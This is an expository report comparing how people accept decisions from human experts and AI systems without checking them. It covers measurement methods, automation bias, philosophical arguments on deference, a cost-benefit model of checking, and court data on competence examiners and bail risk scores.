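# Uncritical acceptance of expert decisions: human experts and AI systems compared

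## What uncritical acceptance is and how it is measured

Uncritical acceptance means adopting an adviser's decision without examining the evidence for it. The adviser may be a person, such as a court psychologist or a senior doctor, or a computer program that produces a diagnosis or a risk score. Researchers in psychology, law, medicine and computer science study how often people accept advice this way, and whether they look less closely at a machine's advice than at an expert's.

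Two invented cases illustrate uncritical acceptance. In the first, a judge must decide whether a defendant is fit to stand trial. A court-appointed psychologist has interviewed the defendant and concluded, on the last page of a report, that the defendant is fit. The judge reads only that page and rules the defendant fit without reading the test scores or interview notes. In the second, a hospital doctor must decide whether a patient has pneumonia. A program has analysed the chest X-ray and displays "pneumonia". The doctor reads this result and prescribes antibiotics without looking at the X-ray.

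Both decisions may be correct. The term describes how the judge and the doctor reached them. It does not imply that they were wrong to defer, since a busy non-specialist may have good reasons to. Uncritical acceptance is also hard to observe from outside, because the court file and the patient's chart would look the same if the judge had gone through every test score and the doctor had studied the X-ray for ten minutes.

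### Trust, reliance and checking

Studies of advice often run together trust, which is an attitude, reliance, which is behaviour, and checking, which is effort.

The most widely used definition of trust in this field comes from Lee and See's 2004 review of research on automation, *Trust in automation*, which defines it as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The agent can be a machine or another person. Reliance is the act of depending on the agent. Trust makes reliance more likely but does not guarantee it. Lee and See mention operators who trust a machine and mean to use it, but have no time to switch it on or find that more trouble than it is worth. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people also sometimes have to rely on a system they do not trust much,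 as a doctor might on a night shift with no colleague to ask.

The distinction matters because researchers have used the word "trust" for quite different measurements. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, give two examples from research on explainable AI. Lai and Tan counted how often participants followed a program's judgement of whether a hotel review was genuine. Cheng and colleagues gave participants a questionnaire about an algorithm for university admissions. Both teams meant to measure trust, but Lai and Tan measured reliance and Cheng and colleagues measured attitude, so their results could point in opposite directions without contradicting each other. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes that researchers still often measure trust by observing reliance.

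Checking means comparing the advice with another source, for example by opening the X-ray, reading the test scores or looking up a citation. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews how people handle false statements from chatbots. It distinguishes checking from the suspicion that may prompt it and the reliance that may follow. Someone may suspect an answer and use it anyway, reject it without finding an error, or check it and still miss the error. Nearly every study in the review measured reliance, but few measured suspicion or checking directly.

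Uncritical acceptance is reliance without checking, but most experiments observe only the reliance. Researchers typically give people some wrong advice and count how many follow it. This measures over-reliance, which means following wrong advice when one would otherwise have decided correctly. Under-reliance is the opposite failure, in which someone rejects right advice and decides wrongly as a result. Over-reliance is decent evidence that scrutiny was missing, but either can occur without the other. A doctor who studies an X-ray carefully, reads it correctly, and then gives way because the program disagrees has over-relied despite checking. If a judge signs a correct report without reading it, the judge has accepted it uncritically, but this isn't over-reliance because the report is correct.

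*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) recommends recording which sources people click on and what follow-up questions they ask, as well as their answers. This comes closer to observing whether people check what they are told, although a click shows only that someone opened the page.

### The judge-advisor design

The standard way to observe reliance in the laboratory is the judge-advisor design. Psychologists first used it to study advice between people, and AI researchers later adopted it with a program as the advisor. The participant, called the "judge" because they make the final decision, answers a question alone, receives advice, and then answers the same question again. The experimenter attributes any change in the answer to the advice. Some of the change could come from having a second look, and only a comparison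 group that answers twice without advice would rule that out.

For numerical answers the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a participant guesses that a photograph shows 40 people, receives the advice "60", and then answers 50. The weight of advice is the participant's shift towards the advice divided by the initial gap between guess and advice, here (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5. Staying at 40 would give 0, and adopting 60 would give 1.

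The formula can give values below 0 or above 1, and sometimes gives no value at all. A final answer of 70 gives 1.5, and a final answer of 30 gives −0.5, a move away from the advice. If the first guess is 59, the denominator shrinks to 1, and a final answer of 62 gives a weight of 3 although the participant has hardly moved. If the first guess is already 60, the formula divides by zero. Researchers therefore usually clip the values at 1. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, clipped them at 5 because their participants marked their confidence on a sliding scale and might end up with more confidence than the advice expressed. Averages from two studies are hard to compare without knowing how each team treated such values.

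An average also doesn't show how individual participants responded. A mean of 0.5 can arise because every participant moved halfway to the advice, or because half adopted it outright and the other half ignored it. Outright adoption looks much more like uncritical acceptance than compromise does.

With a verdict or a diagnosis, people often can't move partway toward the advice, so researchers count how often final answers match the advice (agreement) or how often people change their first answer after seeing it (switching). Neither count distinguishes good advice from bad, so a more detailed analysis also records whether the person or the adviser was right. For a decision with two options, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists the possible outcomes when the first answer and the advice conflict. The table lists that paper's "incorrect self-reliance" as under-reliance.

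| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | right | correct self-reliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance |
| wrong | right | right | correct reliance on the adviser |
| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance |

Where the first answer and the advice already agree, the final answer reveals nothing about reliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build this into their definition. A person's reliance level is the probability of choosing the adviser's answer, given that it differs from the person's own:

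reliance level = Pr(final = advice | advice ≠ own answer)

These measures all require the person's own answer, and asking for it changes the situation. Participants must think about the case before they see any advice, which the judge and the doctor in the opening cases did not do. Guo and colleagues treat this as a benefit because it stops people from anchoring on the advice alone. For studying uncritical acceptance it is more of a handicap, because judge-advisor experiments may well understate how often people accept advice unexamined in ordinary work. The alternative is to show the case and the advice together, which is closer to practice but leaves no first answer to compare with. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 papers they reviewed used the two-step procedure, in which participants answer before they see the advice and again afterward.

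Real advisers also differ from laboratory advisers in ways the design does not capture. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* that theories of advice-taking assume advice is always available. In practice, an expert or a program may decline to give an opinion. Chatbots fit the design worst. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that influence in a long conversation builds up over many turns, and that a user may accept one sentence of a reply and ignore the next, so there is no single piece of advice to accept or reject.

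### The unaided baseline

People also make mistakes without advice, so a simple count of wrong answers after wrong advice overstates the effect of the advice. Suppose that 50% of a group of doctors reach a wrong diagnosis after a program suggests it. If 20% of comparable doctors reach the same wrong diagnosis on the same cases without advice (the unaided baseline), the advice accounts for 50 − 20 = 30 percentage points.

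One can also express the 30 points as a share of the people whom the advice could have harmed. Eighty in every hundred doctors would have avoided the error alone, and the advice misled 30 of them, or 37.5%. (This assumes that the wrong suggestion did not also jolt some of the other twenty into the right answer.)

Definitions that leave out the baseline produce larger figures. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) defines over-reliance as agreeing with an AI when it is incorrect, which would put the figure in the example at 50%. A doctor who settled on the wrong diagnosis before seeing the program display the same one would count as over-relying, even though the program did not affect the doctor's decision.

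The baseline can come from participants' own first answers or from a separate, randomly assigned group that works without advice. Using a separate group lets the advised participants work as they normally would. Either way, the baseline and advised answers must cover the same cases, because an adviser's errors may cluster in hard cases where people do badly even without advice.

Court statistics raise the same problem in another form. A judge who agrees with a risk score in 90% of cases may be following it, or may simply have reached the same view. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models the difference. With some probability J the judge follows the recommendation, and otherwise decides as if it were absent. If the judge's own view would match the recommendation in a share b of cases, and following is unrelated to whether the views match,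 then:

agreement = J + (1 − J) × b

When agreement is 0.9, J is 0.5 if b = 0.8. If b = 0.9, J is 0, meaning the score had no influence. So an agreement rate of 90% alone is consistent with any value of J from 0 to 0.9.

Guo and colleagues have a more basic objection to counting errors case by case, which is that anyone who follows even a very accurate adviser will sometimes repeat its mistakes. They therefore define over-reliance as relying on the adviser more than an ideal decision-maker with the same information would.

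### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of looking at other available evidence. In *Automation*, a report for NASA on experiments that included simulated flight tasks, Skitka distinguishes two kinds of mistake that this bias can cause. An error of commission is acting on a machine's wrong instruction without verifying it or despite contrary information, as when a doctor treats a healthy patient because the screen displays "pneumonia". An error of omission is missing a problem because the machine failed to flag it, as when a doctor overlooks a broken rib because the screen displays nothing.

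To measure omission errors, Skitka compared participants who had an automated aid with a baseline group who did not. Both groups watched gauges and a map through 100 events that called for a response. The aid announced all but six of the events, so both groups faced those six unprompted. Commission errors had no such baseline, because participants without the aid never received a false instruction. In medicine the comparison is possible, since a doctor working without a program can reach the same wrong diagnosis as the program.

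Human advisers can cause both kinds of error too. For example, a judge may overlook a defendant's earlier stay in a psychiatric hospital because the psychologist's report leaves it out. An experiment that finds automation bias shows that people neglect evidence when a machine advises them, but it needs a human adviser as well to show whether they would neglect it as much for a human expert.

Two other terms do make that comparison. Algorithm aversion is using advice less because it comes from an algorithm rather than a person, and algorithm appreciation is using it more for the same reason. Definitions of aversion vary somewhat. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes it as cutting back after seeing an algorithm make errors. *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) uses the term for any heavier discounting of algorithmic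 advice, "particularly after observing an algorithm make a mistake". The same person could easily show appreciation before seeing an error and aversion after it.

Aversion and appreciation describe the difference between the weight people give to a human's advice and to a program's, so they don't measure how much people accept either. If people give a human's advice a weight of 0.8 and a program's 0.7, they show aversion while still relying heavily on the program's advice. Weights of 0.2 and 0.1 would show the same aversion with hardly any acceptance. Neither term implies a mistake, because giving more weight to correct advice improves decisions.

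### What a fair comparison needs

The cleanest way to compare human and machine advisers is the source-label experiment, in which participants all get the same advice, but some are told it came from a human and others that it came from an AI. The advice must be identical so that only the source can explain a preference. If a psychologist wrote one report and a program the other, people might prefer one for its length, fluency or accuracy, and the experimenter could not tell whether they preferred the text or its source.

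The stated accuracy of the human and AI advisers should also be equal. Vodrahalli and colleagues told both of their groups that the adviser was 80% accurate. Without such a figure, participants rely on their own guesses about how good people and programs are at the task, and any difference between the groups may reflect those guesses. Fixing the figure isolates the effect of the label but makes the experiment less realistic, because judges and doctors usually have such beliefs and rarely have an accuracy figure for a colleague.

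A study can measure uncritical acceptance only if some of the advice is wrong. In the first two experiments by Bogert and colleagues, participants estimated the number of people in a photograph, and the advice was always the true number. Following it more closely could only improve their estimates, so these experiments could not distinguish sensible use of advice from uncritical acceptance. The third experiment could, because half of the advice was double the true number.

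The human adviser must also be an expert, which is the condition such experiments are most likely to fail to meet. Vodrahalli and colleagues compared AI with a group of the participants' peers. Bogert and colleagues compared an algorithm "trained on 5000 images" with the average guess of 5,000 other people. This was reasonable, because large crowds often guess well and people take them seriously. But a crowd has no licence, training or experience in the job, and people who prefer an algorithm to a crowd might still prefer a senior radiologist to the algorithm.

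For the hospital case, a fair experiment might give doctors a set of written X-ray diagnoses, a few of which the researchers know are wrong. Half of these doctors would see a senior radiologist's name on each diagnosis, and the other half would see the name of a program, with the same accuracy figure for both. A separate group would read the same X-rays with no advice. The software would also record whether each doctor opened the X-ray before deciding.

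## Theory: when accepting an expert's decision without checking is reasonable

A judge who relies on the conclusion of a psychologist's report without checking the test scores may be acting reasonably, because reading the scores takes time and the judge may be unable to interpret them. Philosophers disagree about how far such deference should go. They write mostly about human experts, but their arguments apply to AI systems with little change.

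### Relying on experts without knowing their reasons

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) is the classic defence of deferring to experts. Hardwig believes many things without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He could gather the evidence for any one of these beliefs but not for all of them. On his account, a layperson has good reason to believe a claim if they have good reason to think that an expert has good reasons for it. The layperson's evidence is about the expert, for instance that the expert has carried out the necessary inquiry. This holds even if the layperson could not conduct that inquiry or understand its results. If being rational required people to have the evidence themselves, Hardwig argues, they would become less rational as their society came to know more, because each of them would hold the evidence for a smaller share of what they believe.

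Hardwig concludes that rationality sometimes consists in "passively and uncritically accepting what we are given to believe". A layperson may raise objections, but only the expert can judge them, and the layperson may have to drop an objection that still seems sound. A patient who hears conflicting medical opinions should not read up on the illness and make a diagnosis. He does allow a layperson to refuse to defer on the grounds that the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. If the best experts disagree, the layperson should suspend belief or, where that is impossible, choose on admittedly non-rational grounds. A judge with conflicting reports from two psychologists often has to choose this way, because the court has to rule.

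In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) objects that Hardwig makes trust in experts look blind. A novice who cannot assess the experts' reasons may still have grounds for believing one expert over another. Goldman lists five such grounds: the arguments each expert gives, agreement from other experts, credentials and ratings, signs of interest or bias, and past track records.

Some of the evidence a novice can use to choose between experts is weak. A novice can notice that one expert answers every objection while a rival leaves several unanswered, but a well-coached witness can create the same impression. Evidence of an expert's interests is easier to use. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

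He thinks track records may be the best source of evidence. A novice can check some of an expert's past answers because some claims that only an expert can assess at first become plain to everyone later. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day can look up and see whether it happens. Similarly, a patient can often tell whether a treatment worked.

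Track records suit some decisions much better than others. A hospital can test a program on thousands of old X-rays for which it knows the final diagnosis, and could test its senior doctors in the same way. But no later event reveals whether a defendant was fit to stand trial, so neither a psychologist nor a program can build up this kind of track record on that question.

### Whether an expert's view should replace one's own reasons

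In her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*, the philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues for a stronger form of deference. *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey 2018) sets out her view before arguing against it. For Zagzebski, an authority's belief is a "preemptive" reason, meaning that it replaces a person's other reasons instead of being weighed with them. For example, a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it still has other reasons to stop or keep going, such as the price of a ticket or being late, but does not weigh them. A person may treat an expert's belief this way if they conscientiously judge that believing the expert is more likely to lead them to the truth than working the matter out alone.

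The main argument for accepting an expert's decision without checking comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose a program is right more often than a certain doctor, and the doctor gives its output extra weight but sometimes overrules it. The doctor errs at the program's rate when following it and at the doctor's own, higher rate when overruling it. The doctor can therefore match the program's accuracy only by always following it. Zagzebski adds an example from experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People guess green on about 75% of trials, so they are right only 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5% of the time.

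Lackey objects that someone who sets aside their own reasons can no longer notice when an authority has gone wrong. Zagzebski considers a physician who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life, and replies that the patient may stop regarding the physician as an authority. But the prescription seems absurd only because of what the patient already knows about pills, and the physician's word has just replaced that knowledge. If the patient may use that knowledge to decide whether the physician still deserves authority, the patient is weighing evidence after all.

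Lackey also rejects Raz's argument, because a person could match the expert's accuracy by always giving the expert's view more weight than their own, without discarding anything. They would do even better by following the expert except when they know the expert is wrong. She proposes treating experts as advisers whose testimony is evidence to weigh, as jurors do with expert witnesses. In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, she adds the problem of experts who exploit deference. In *Episztemikus tekintély*, Forrai cites her example of doctors who touched women patients improperly.

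Defenders of preemption have answered by narrowing it. Constantin and Grundmann, in *Epistemic Authority*, explain it as a case of "undercutting defeat", where new information shows that a piece of evidence no longer supports a conclusion. Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, gives the example of objects that look red. If a trustworthy colleague says a red lamp is shining on them, their appearance is no longer evidence that they are red, however vivid it is. An expert's verdict similarly undercuts a layperson's own evidence, because the expert has normally already considered that evidence, and with more skill. A layperson who adds it to the verdict counts it twice or weighs it badly.

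Grundmann agrees with Lackey that Zagzebski's reply fails, because reasons that no longer count cannot be used to challenge the expert's authority. For him, though, the expert's word replaces only reasons that belong to the expert's own field. The patient can still reason that nobody has ever heard of anyone taking 4,000 pills an hour, so other doctors must disagree with this one. A layperson can also point to a contradiction, or to a conflict with another science. Grundmann accepts that such reasons will not always be enough, and that in an isolated community with no access to other medical opinion, it could be rational to believe the physician.

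He thinks this drawback is acceptable because correct expert judgements often seem absurd too. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host opens another door, with no car behind it, and offers to let the contestant switch to the third. Switching raises the chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3, yet about 85% of people in studies do not switch. People who overruled experts whenever the experts seemed obviously wrong would reject the mathematicians' correct advice to switch.

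Grundmann's version adds that the expert's view replaces the layperson's evidence only if the layperson has no reason to think that the expert lacks some of it. At work, people often have such a reason. A program that analyses only the X-ray has no data on the fever that the doctor measured this morning, and a psychologist who interviewed a defendant in March has not seen how the defendant behaves in court in June. Even on this theory, the doctor and the judge should use evidence that the adviser lacks.

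The remaining disagreement between Lackey and Grundmann is largely about how often people are right when they feel sure that an expert is wrong, which is an empirical question. A simple model can show how much depends on the answer.

### A simple model of checking

Suppose someone receives a decision from an adviser and can either accept it or check it first. Let p be the chance that the decision is right. Let d be the chance that a check corrects a wrong decision, and f the chance that it overturns a right one. An error causes a loss L, and checking costs c in time and effort. Checking is worthwhile if

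(1 − p)dL − pfL > c

Checking prevents an expected loss of (1 − p)dL and causes an expected loss of pfL by replacing right decisions with wrong ones. The gain from checking, before subtracting its cost, is the first amount minus the second.

Suppose a program reads chest X-rays, with L = 100 and c = 2. A junior doctor who checks the program corrects half its errors (d = 0.5) and overturns 5% of its right answers (f = 0.05). A chest specialist corrects 80% of its errors and overturns 2% of its right answers.

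| Program's accuracy | Checker | Loss prevented | Loss caused | Gain | Better choice at c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | junior doctor | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | accept |
| 90% | specialist | 8 | 1.8 | 6.2 | check |
| 98% | specialist | 1.6 | 1.96 | −0.36 | accept |

With the 90% program, the junior doctor should accept the result and the specialist should check it. With the 98% program, the specialist should accept the result too, even if checking took no time or effort, because checking would introduce more errors than it removed.

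Rearranging the formula gives the accuracy below which a person should check:

p < (d − c/L) / (d + f)

This comes to about 87% for the junior doctor and 95% for the specialist. If checking uses no resources, the condition simplifies to d/f > p/(1 − p), so the checker's ratio of good corrections to bad ones must exceed the odds that the adviser is right. The specialist's ratio is 0.8/0.02 = 40, which exceeds the odds for the 90% program (9 to 1) but not for the 98% program (49 to 1).

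Higher stakes do not always make checking more worthwhile, because a larger L multiplies the harm of a bad correction as much as the benefit of a good one. If L rises from 100 to 1,000, the junior doctor's gain with the 90% program rises from 0.5 to 5, which is now enough to justify checking, but the specialist's gain with the 98% program falls from −0.36 to −3.6.

The model also shows that the two sides of the dispute about preemption make different assumptions about the person checking. Raz's argument assumes someone who does more harm than good by overruling the expert. Lackey's rule of following the expert except when one knows the expert is wrong amounts to checking with f = 0, so that one never rejects a right decision. Suppose a patient can do this and notices only a tenth of a 98% accurate doctor's errors, such as a plainly absurd prescription. The gain is 0.02 × 0.1 × 100 = 0.2,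 and noticing an absurdity takes almost no effort. But if the patient also rejects one right decision in a hundred because it seems absurd, the loss is 0.98, and the patient would do better to defer. The Monty Hall puzzle gives reason to doubt that f is anywhere near 0 when the truth is counterintuitive.

Whether someone over-trusts an adviser therefore depends on the adviser's accuracy and on the person's own skill at checking. Suppose the specialist accepts every diagnosis unchecked, both from a program that is right 90% of the time and from a senior radiologist who is right 98% of the time. The specialist over-trusts only the program. The junior doctor could also accept every diagnosis from the program without over-trusting it. So accepting a human's and a machine's decisions equally often doesn't show equal over-trust, unless the two are equally accurate and equally easy to check.

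In practice, people have to estimate these quantities. The relevant p is the chance that this particular decision is right, given everything the person knows, so it falls if the X-ray is blurred or the psychologist has a financial interest in the case. Goldman's five sources are ways of estimating it. The checker's d is harder to estimate. It may be well below the checker's accuracy when working alone, because an adviser's errors may cluster in hard cases.

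### What the model leaves out

The model treats each decision separately, but many people may use the same adviser. Suppose a thousand doctors each see one patient with the same unusual shadow on an X-ray. If each doctor consults a different adviser and 2% of these advisers misread the shadow, 20 patients get a wrong diagnosis, but if all the doctors use one program that misreads it, all thousand patients do. Each doctor who checks might also expose a fault that affects everyone else, but a doctor who compares c only with the loss to one patient leaves out that benefit.

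Asking another user of the same program doesn't help much. Goldman uses probability theory to show why. If one expert already believes a claim, a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if the second is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. A guru's blind follower agrees either way, so their agreement adds nothing. The same is true of someone who copies the guru 80% of the time, whether the guru is right or wrong. In *When experts disagree*, Coady disputes the general principle that dependent opinions carry no extra weight, arguing that Goldman's proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. But a colleague who merely repeats what the same program displayed closely fits Goldman's description of a blind follower.

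The model also uses a single loss L, although an error usually costs the person who decides and the person it harms different amounts. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers on programs that compute risk scores. Many did not consider the programs particularly reliable but preferred to use them because doing so reduced their own professional risk. If a judge gets no blame for following a wrong score but full blame for departing from a right one, the term (1 − p)dL is zero for that judge. Checking then never benefits the judge, however many errors it would catch that harm defendants.

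Skill also changes over time. Jovchevski and colleagues warn that people who rely on a system lose skills or never develop them. If the specialist stops reading X-rays and declines to the junior doctor's level, the gain from checking the 90% program drops from 6.2 to 0.5. Accepting the program's readings unchecked is then reasonable, but only because the specialist spent years accepting them when they should have been checked. Lackey argues similarly that someone who has ignored all evidence except a human authority's word has little to fall back on if that authority turns out to be unreliable.

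Finally, judges and doctors may have a duty to decide for themselves. Lackey describes an oncologist who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, relying only on a diagnosis that a competent colleague passed on in a brief conversation. The diagnosis is right, but the oncologist cannot answer the patient's questions about it. Lackey argues that an expert who makes such a statement must be able to respond to questions and challenges. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that when a decision has grave consequences for someone, the person who makes it must be able to justify it with reasons from the case, and that the system's having usually been right is not enough.

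This duty can conflict with accuracy. In 10,000 cases, the 98% program makes 200 errors. A specialist who checked every case and acted on every disagreement would correct 160 of these errors but overturn 196 right answers, a net increase of 36 errors. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deferring to a system can be rational when it far outperforms people on a task they cannot verify, and that human intervention might then even be undesirable. A specialist could also study each X-ray to explain the program's diagnosis without ever changing it. That would meet Lackey's demand for answers, but a specialist who never overrules the program is hardly exercising independent judgement.

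### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows a wrong output without looking at the evidence against it, as when a doctor follows a program without opening the X-ray. In the strong form, the person looks at that evidence and follows the output anyway, as when the doctor opens the X-ray and sees signs that contradict the program. Both forms require contrary evidence that the person could reasonably have recognised, so a doctor with an impossible workload does not count as biased.

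In this report, only weak bias counts as uncritical acceptance, because the strongly biased doctor has examined the evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues regard weak bias as a form of negligence and strong bias as excessive deference, in which the person treats the system's judgement as more credible than their own simply because it comes from the system. But the checking model qualifies the charge of negligence. If a check would introduce more errors than it removed, a doctor who skips it does the patient no harm on average, even when the X-ray is one click away.

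Strong bias is harder to demonstrate. Jovchevski and colleagues' main example is a 2025 experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 trained pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 AI-assisted estimates, the pathologists abandoned their own assessment for the AI's conflicting one. This improved the estimate in 29 cases and made it worse in 38. Jovchevski and colleagues count those 38 cases, about 7% of the 560, as strong bias.

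Jovchevski and colleagues argue that over-trust depends on how reliable the system is, not on how confident the user feels, so these pathologists' trust in the AI would not be rational merely because they were unsure of themselves. They imagine a loan officer who tentatively judges an applicant creditworthy, while a scoring program rates the applicant as high-risk. The officer knows that people with irregular gig income, like this applicant, were underrepresented in the program's data, but follows the score because it has generally been accurate. The charge of bias is convincing here because the officer ignores specific grounds for a lower p in this case.

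The pathologists are a less convincing example, because even sensible deference produces some harmful changes. Comparing the 38 harmful changes with the 29 helpful ones is more informative and suggests they gained nothing overall by deferring. But if harmful and helpful changes were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in three.

The distinction also applies to human advisers. A judge who reads only the psychologist's conclusion acts like the weakly biased doctor, while one who adopts the conclusion despite finding a test score that contradicts it acts like the strongly biased doctor. Hardwig would often call this second kind of deference rational in a layperson, who may have to give up an objection "even though it still seems good to him". Jovchevski and colleagues, however, write about trained professionals with a duty to judge, and a pathologist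 has much better grounds than a patient for standing by an objection about tumour cells. On a psychological question, the judge has a professional's duty but something close to a layperson's skill, so the two accounts conflict on whether the judge should defer.

A human expert can also make strong deference unnecessary by answering questions. The judge can ask the psychologist about the contradictory test score, and a good explanation would remove the conflict. If a program displays only a number, its user cannot ask for an explanation and must either overrule the program or follow it against the evidence.

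There is some evidence that people go against their own judgment more readily for a machine than for a human expert. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, in which participants saw another player's past choices and then decided whether to cooperate with that player. Among those who thought the other player very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated when they received no advice, and 44% did when advice labelled as coming from an AI recommended it. Advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect. The participants who followed the AI did so against their own reading of the other player's record, as strong bias requires. But the task was to predict a stranger's next move in a game, and an "expert" on that question has much less standing than a senior doctor or a court psychologist.

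## Court records: how often judges follow human examiners and risk scores

Court files record both the advice a judge received and the ruling that followed, so researchers can count how often the two match. The best-studied human advice comes from the psychologists and psychiatrists who examine defendants for competence to stand trial, and the best-studied machine advice is the risk scores that US judges see at bail hearings. Judges adopt the examiners' opinions almost every time and often depart from the scores. The records alone can't establish that judges trust people more than machines, because competence and bail rulings differ in so many other ways.

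### Examiners of competence to stand trial

In the United States, a defendant is competent to stand trial if they understand the proceedings and can help their lawyer. When someone raises a doubt, the court orders a psychologist or psychiatrist to examine the defendant and write a report. The judge then rules and may reject the report's conclusion.

Judges typically agree with the examiner in more than 90% of cases. In Alabama, they accepted the examiner's opinion for 327 of 328 defendants whom the courts had sent for evaluation. In Akron, Ohio, a court for defendants with mental illness ruled as the examiner advised in all 80 cases that researchers analysed, according to *Court-Ordered Evaluations From a Mental Health Court* (2018).

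Examiners disagree with each other so often that these figures are unlikely to come from judges studying every report and finding it sound. The best evidence comes from Hawaii, where the courts appoint three examiners in each felony case and the law forbids them to discuss it with one another. Gowensmith, Murrie and Boccaccini collected 716 competence reports from 241 cases there, and summarised their findings in *Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (The Jury Expert, 2013). In initial evaluations, all three examiners agreed in 71% of cases, finding the defendant competent in 59% and incompetent in 12%. When examiners re-evaluated defendants who had received treatment, unanimous agreement fell to 61%.

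Two examiners picked at random from the three would agree in every unanimous case and in a third of the split ones, which comes to 0.71 + 0.29/3, or about 81%. So two trained people who have both examined the defendant agree 81% of the time, while Alabama judges, who had not, agreed with the examiner 99.7% of the time. The formula for separating influence from coincidence, agreement = J + (1 − J) × b, gives a rough idea of what this implies. If a judge's own view would match the examiner's as often as a second examiner's does, b is 0.81, and

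J = (0.997 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.98

On this estimate the examiner's opinion settled the ruling in about 98% of cases. The value of b comes from another state, and examiners agree more often in some places than in others. At a New York City clinic in the 1970s, pairs of psychiatrists disagreed in only 35 of 1,071 cases. Even with that figure, J is about 0.91. (The clinic's figure also leaves out the defendants whom the first psychiatrist found too uncertain to classify.)

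A judge could read every page of a report and be persuaded by it, so a high J does not show that judges skipped the reasoning. But there are some signs that judges gave the reports little scrutiny, and these are about as close as court records come to showing uncritical acceptance. *Competency to Stand Trial* explains that examiners rarely have to defend their opinions in court, because a hearing takes place only if one of the lawyers disputes the report. In Alabama, the reports often lacked information that state law required, but judges still accepted them. They also tended to regard the examiner as the expert and preferred to let the examiner decide.

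Judges follow examiners less often when the examiners disagree. *Court-Ordered Evaluations From a Mental Health Court* reports Hawaii data on 182 initial evaluations. The court followed the examiners in 97% of cases where they all found the defendant competent and in every case where they all found the defendant incompetent. When the examiners split, the court sided with the majority in 78.3% of cases. Weighting these rates by how often each situation arose gives an overall agreement rate of about 92%, which hides the lower rate in split cases.

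*Court-Ordered Evaluations From a Mental Health Court* also presents data from Indianapolis, where two professionals examined each of 96 defendants. The judge agreed in all 26 cases where both examiners found the defendant competent and in 40 of the 45 where both found the defendant incompetent. In the remaining 25 cases, where the examiners disagreed, the judge ruled 13 defendants competent and 12 incompetent.

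A court that appoints only one examiner doesn't find out when another would have disagreed. If Hawaii's courts had picked one of their three examiners at random, they would have picked the outvoted one in about 10% of initial cases (a third of the 29% in which the examiners disagreed). Gowensmith and colleagues, quoted in the blog post *How competent are the competency evaluators?* (2011), argue that a court with a single examiner is more likely to follow an incorrect opinion that other evaluations would have shown to be a minority view.

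When Hawaii's judges overruled examiners on competence, they usually found the defendant incompetent, which delays a trial but avoids trying someone who can't follow it. In a few cases they did so against the opinion of all three examiners. On legal sanity, the defendant's state of mind at the time of the crime, examiners were unanimous in only 55% of cases. Judges followed the majority opinion in 91% of cases, according to *How reliable are forensic evaluations of legal sanity?*, and usually found the defendant sane when they departed from it.

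Judges overruled examiners most often on whether to release patients sent to a psychiatric hospital after an insanity verdict. The Jury Expert reports that judges tended to keep patients in hospital even when most examiners thought them ready to leave. Among the 43 patients whom the courts released, 34.5% of those with the examiners' unanimous support returned to hospital within three years, compared with 71.4% of those on whom the examiners had disagreed. The percentages are imprecise with so few patients, but they suggest that disagreement among experts is a reason for caution.

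### Kentucky's bail recommendations

A judge at a bail hearing decides, often within minutes, the conditions for a defendant's release before trial. The judge may require money bail, which the defendant must pay to leave jail, or release the defendant without it. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?*, Kentucky has used risk scores in these decisions since 1976. The scores estimate the chance that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again.

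In June 2011 the state added to the score a recommendation that judges set no money bail for defendants with low or moderate scores. Judges could overrule this default. If they had always followed it, the release rate for these defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that it rose by four points, from 63% to 67%. The median judge overruled the default about two-thirds of the time.

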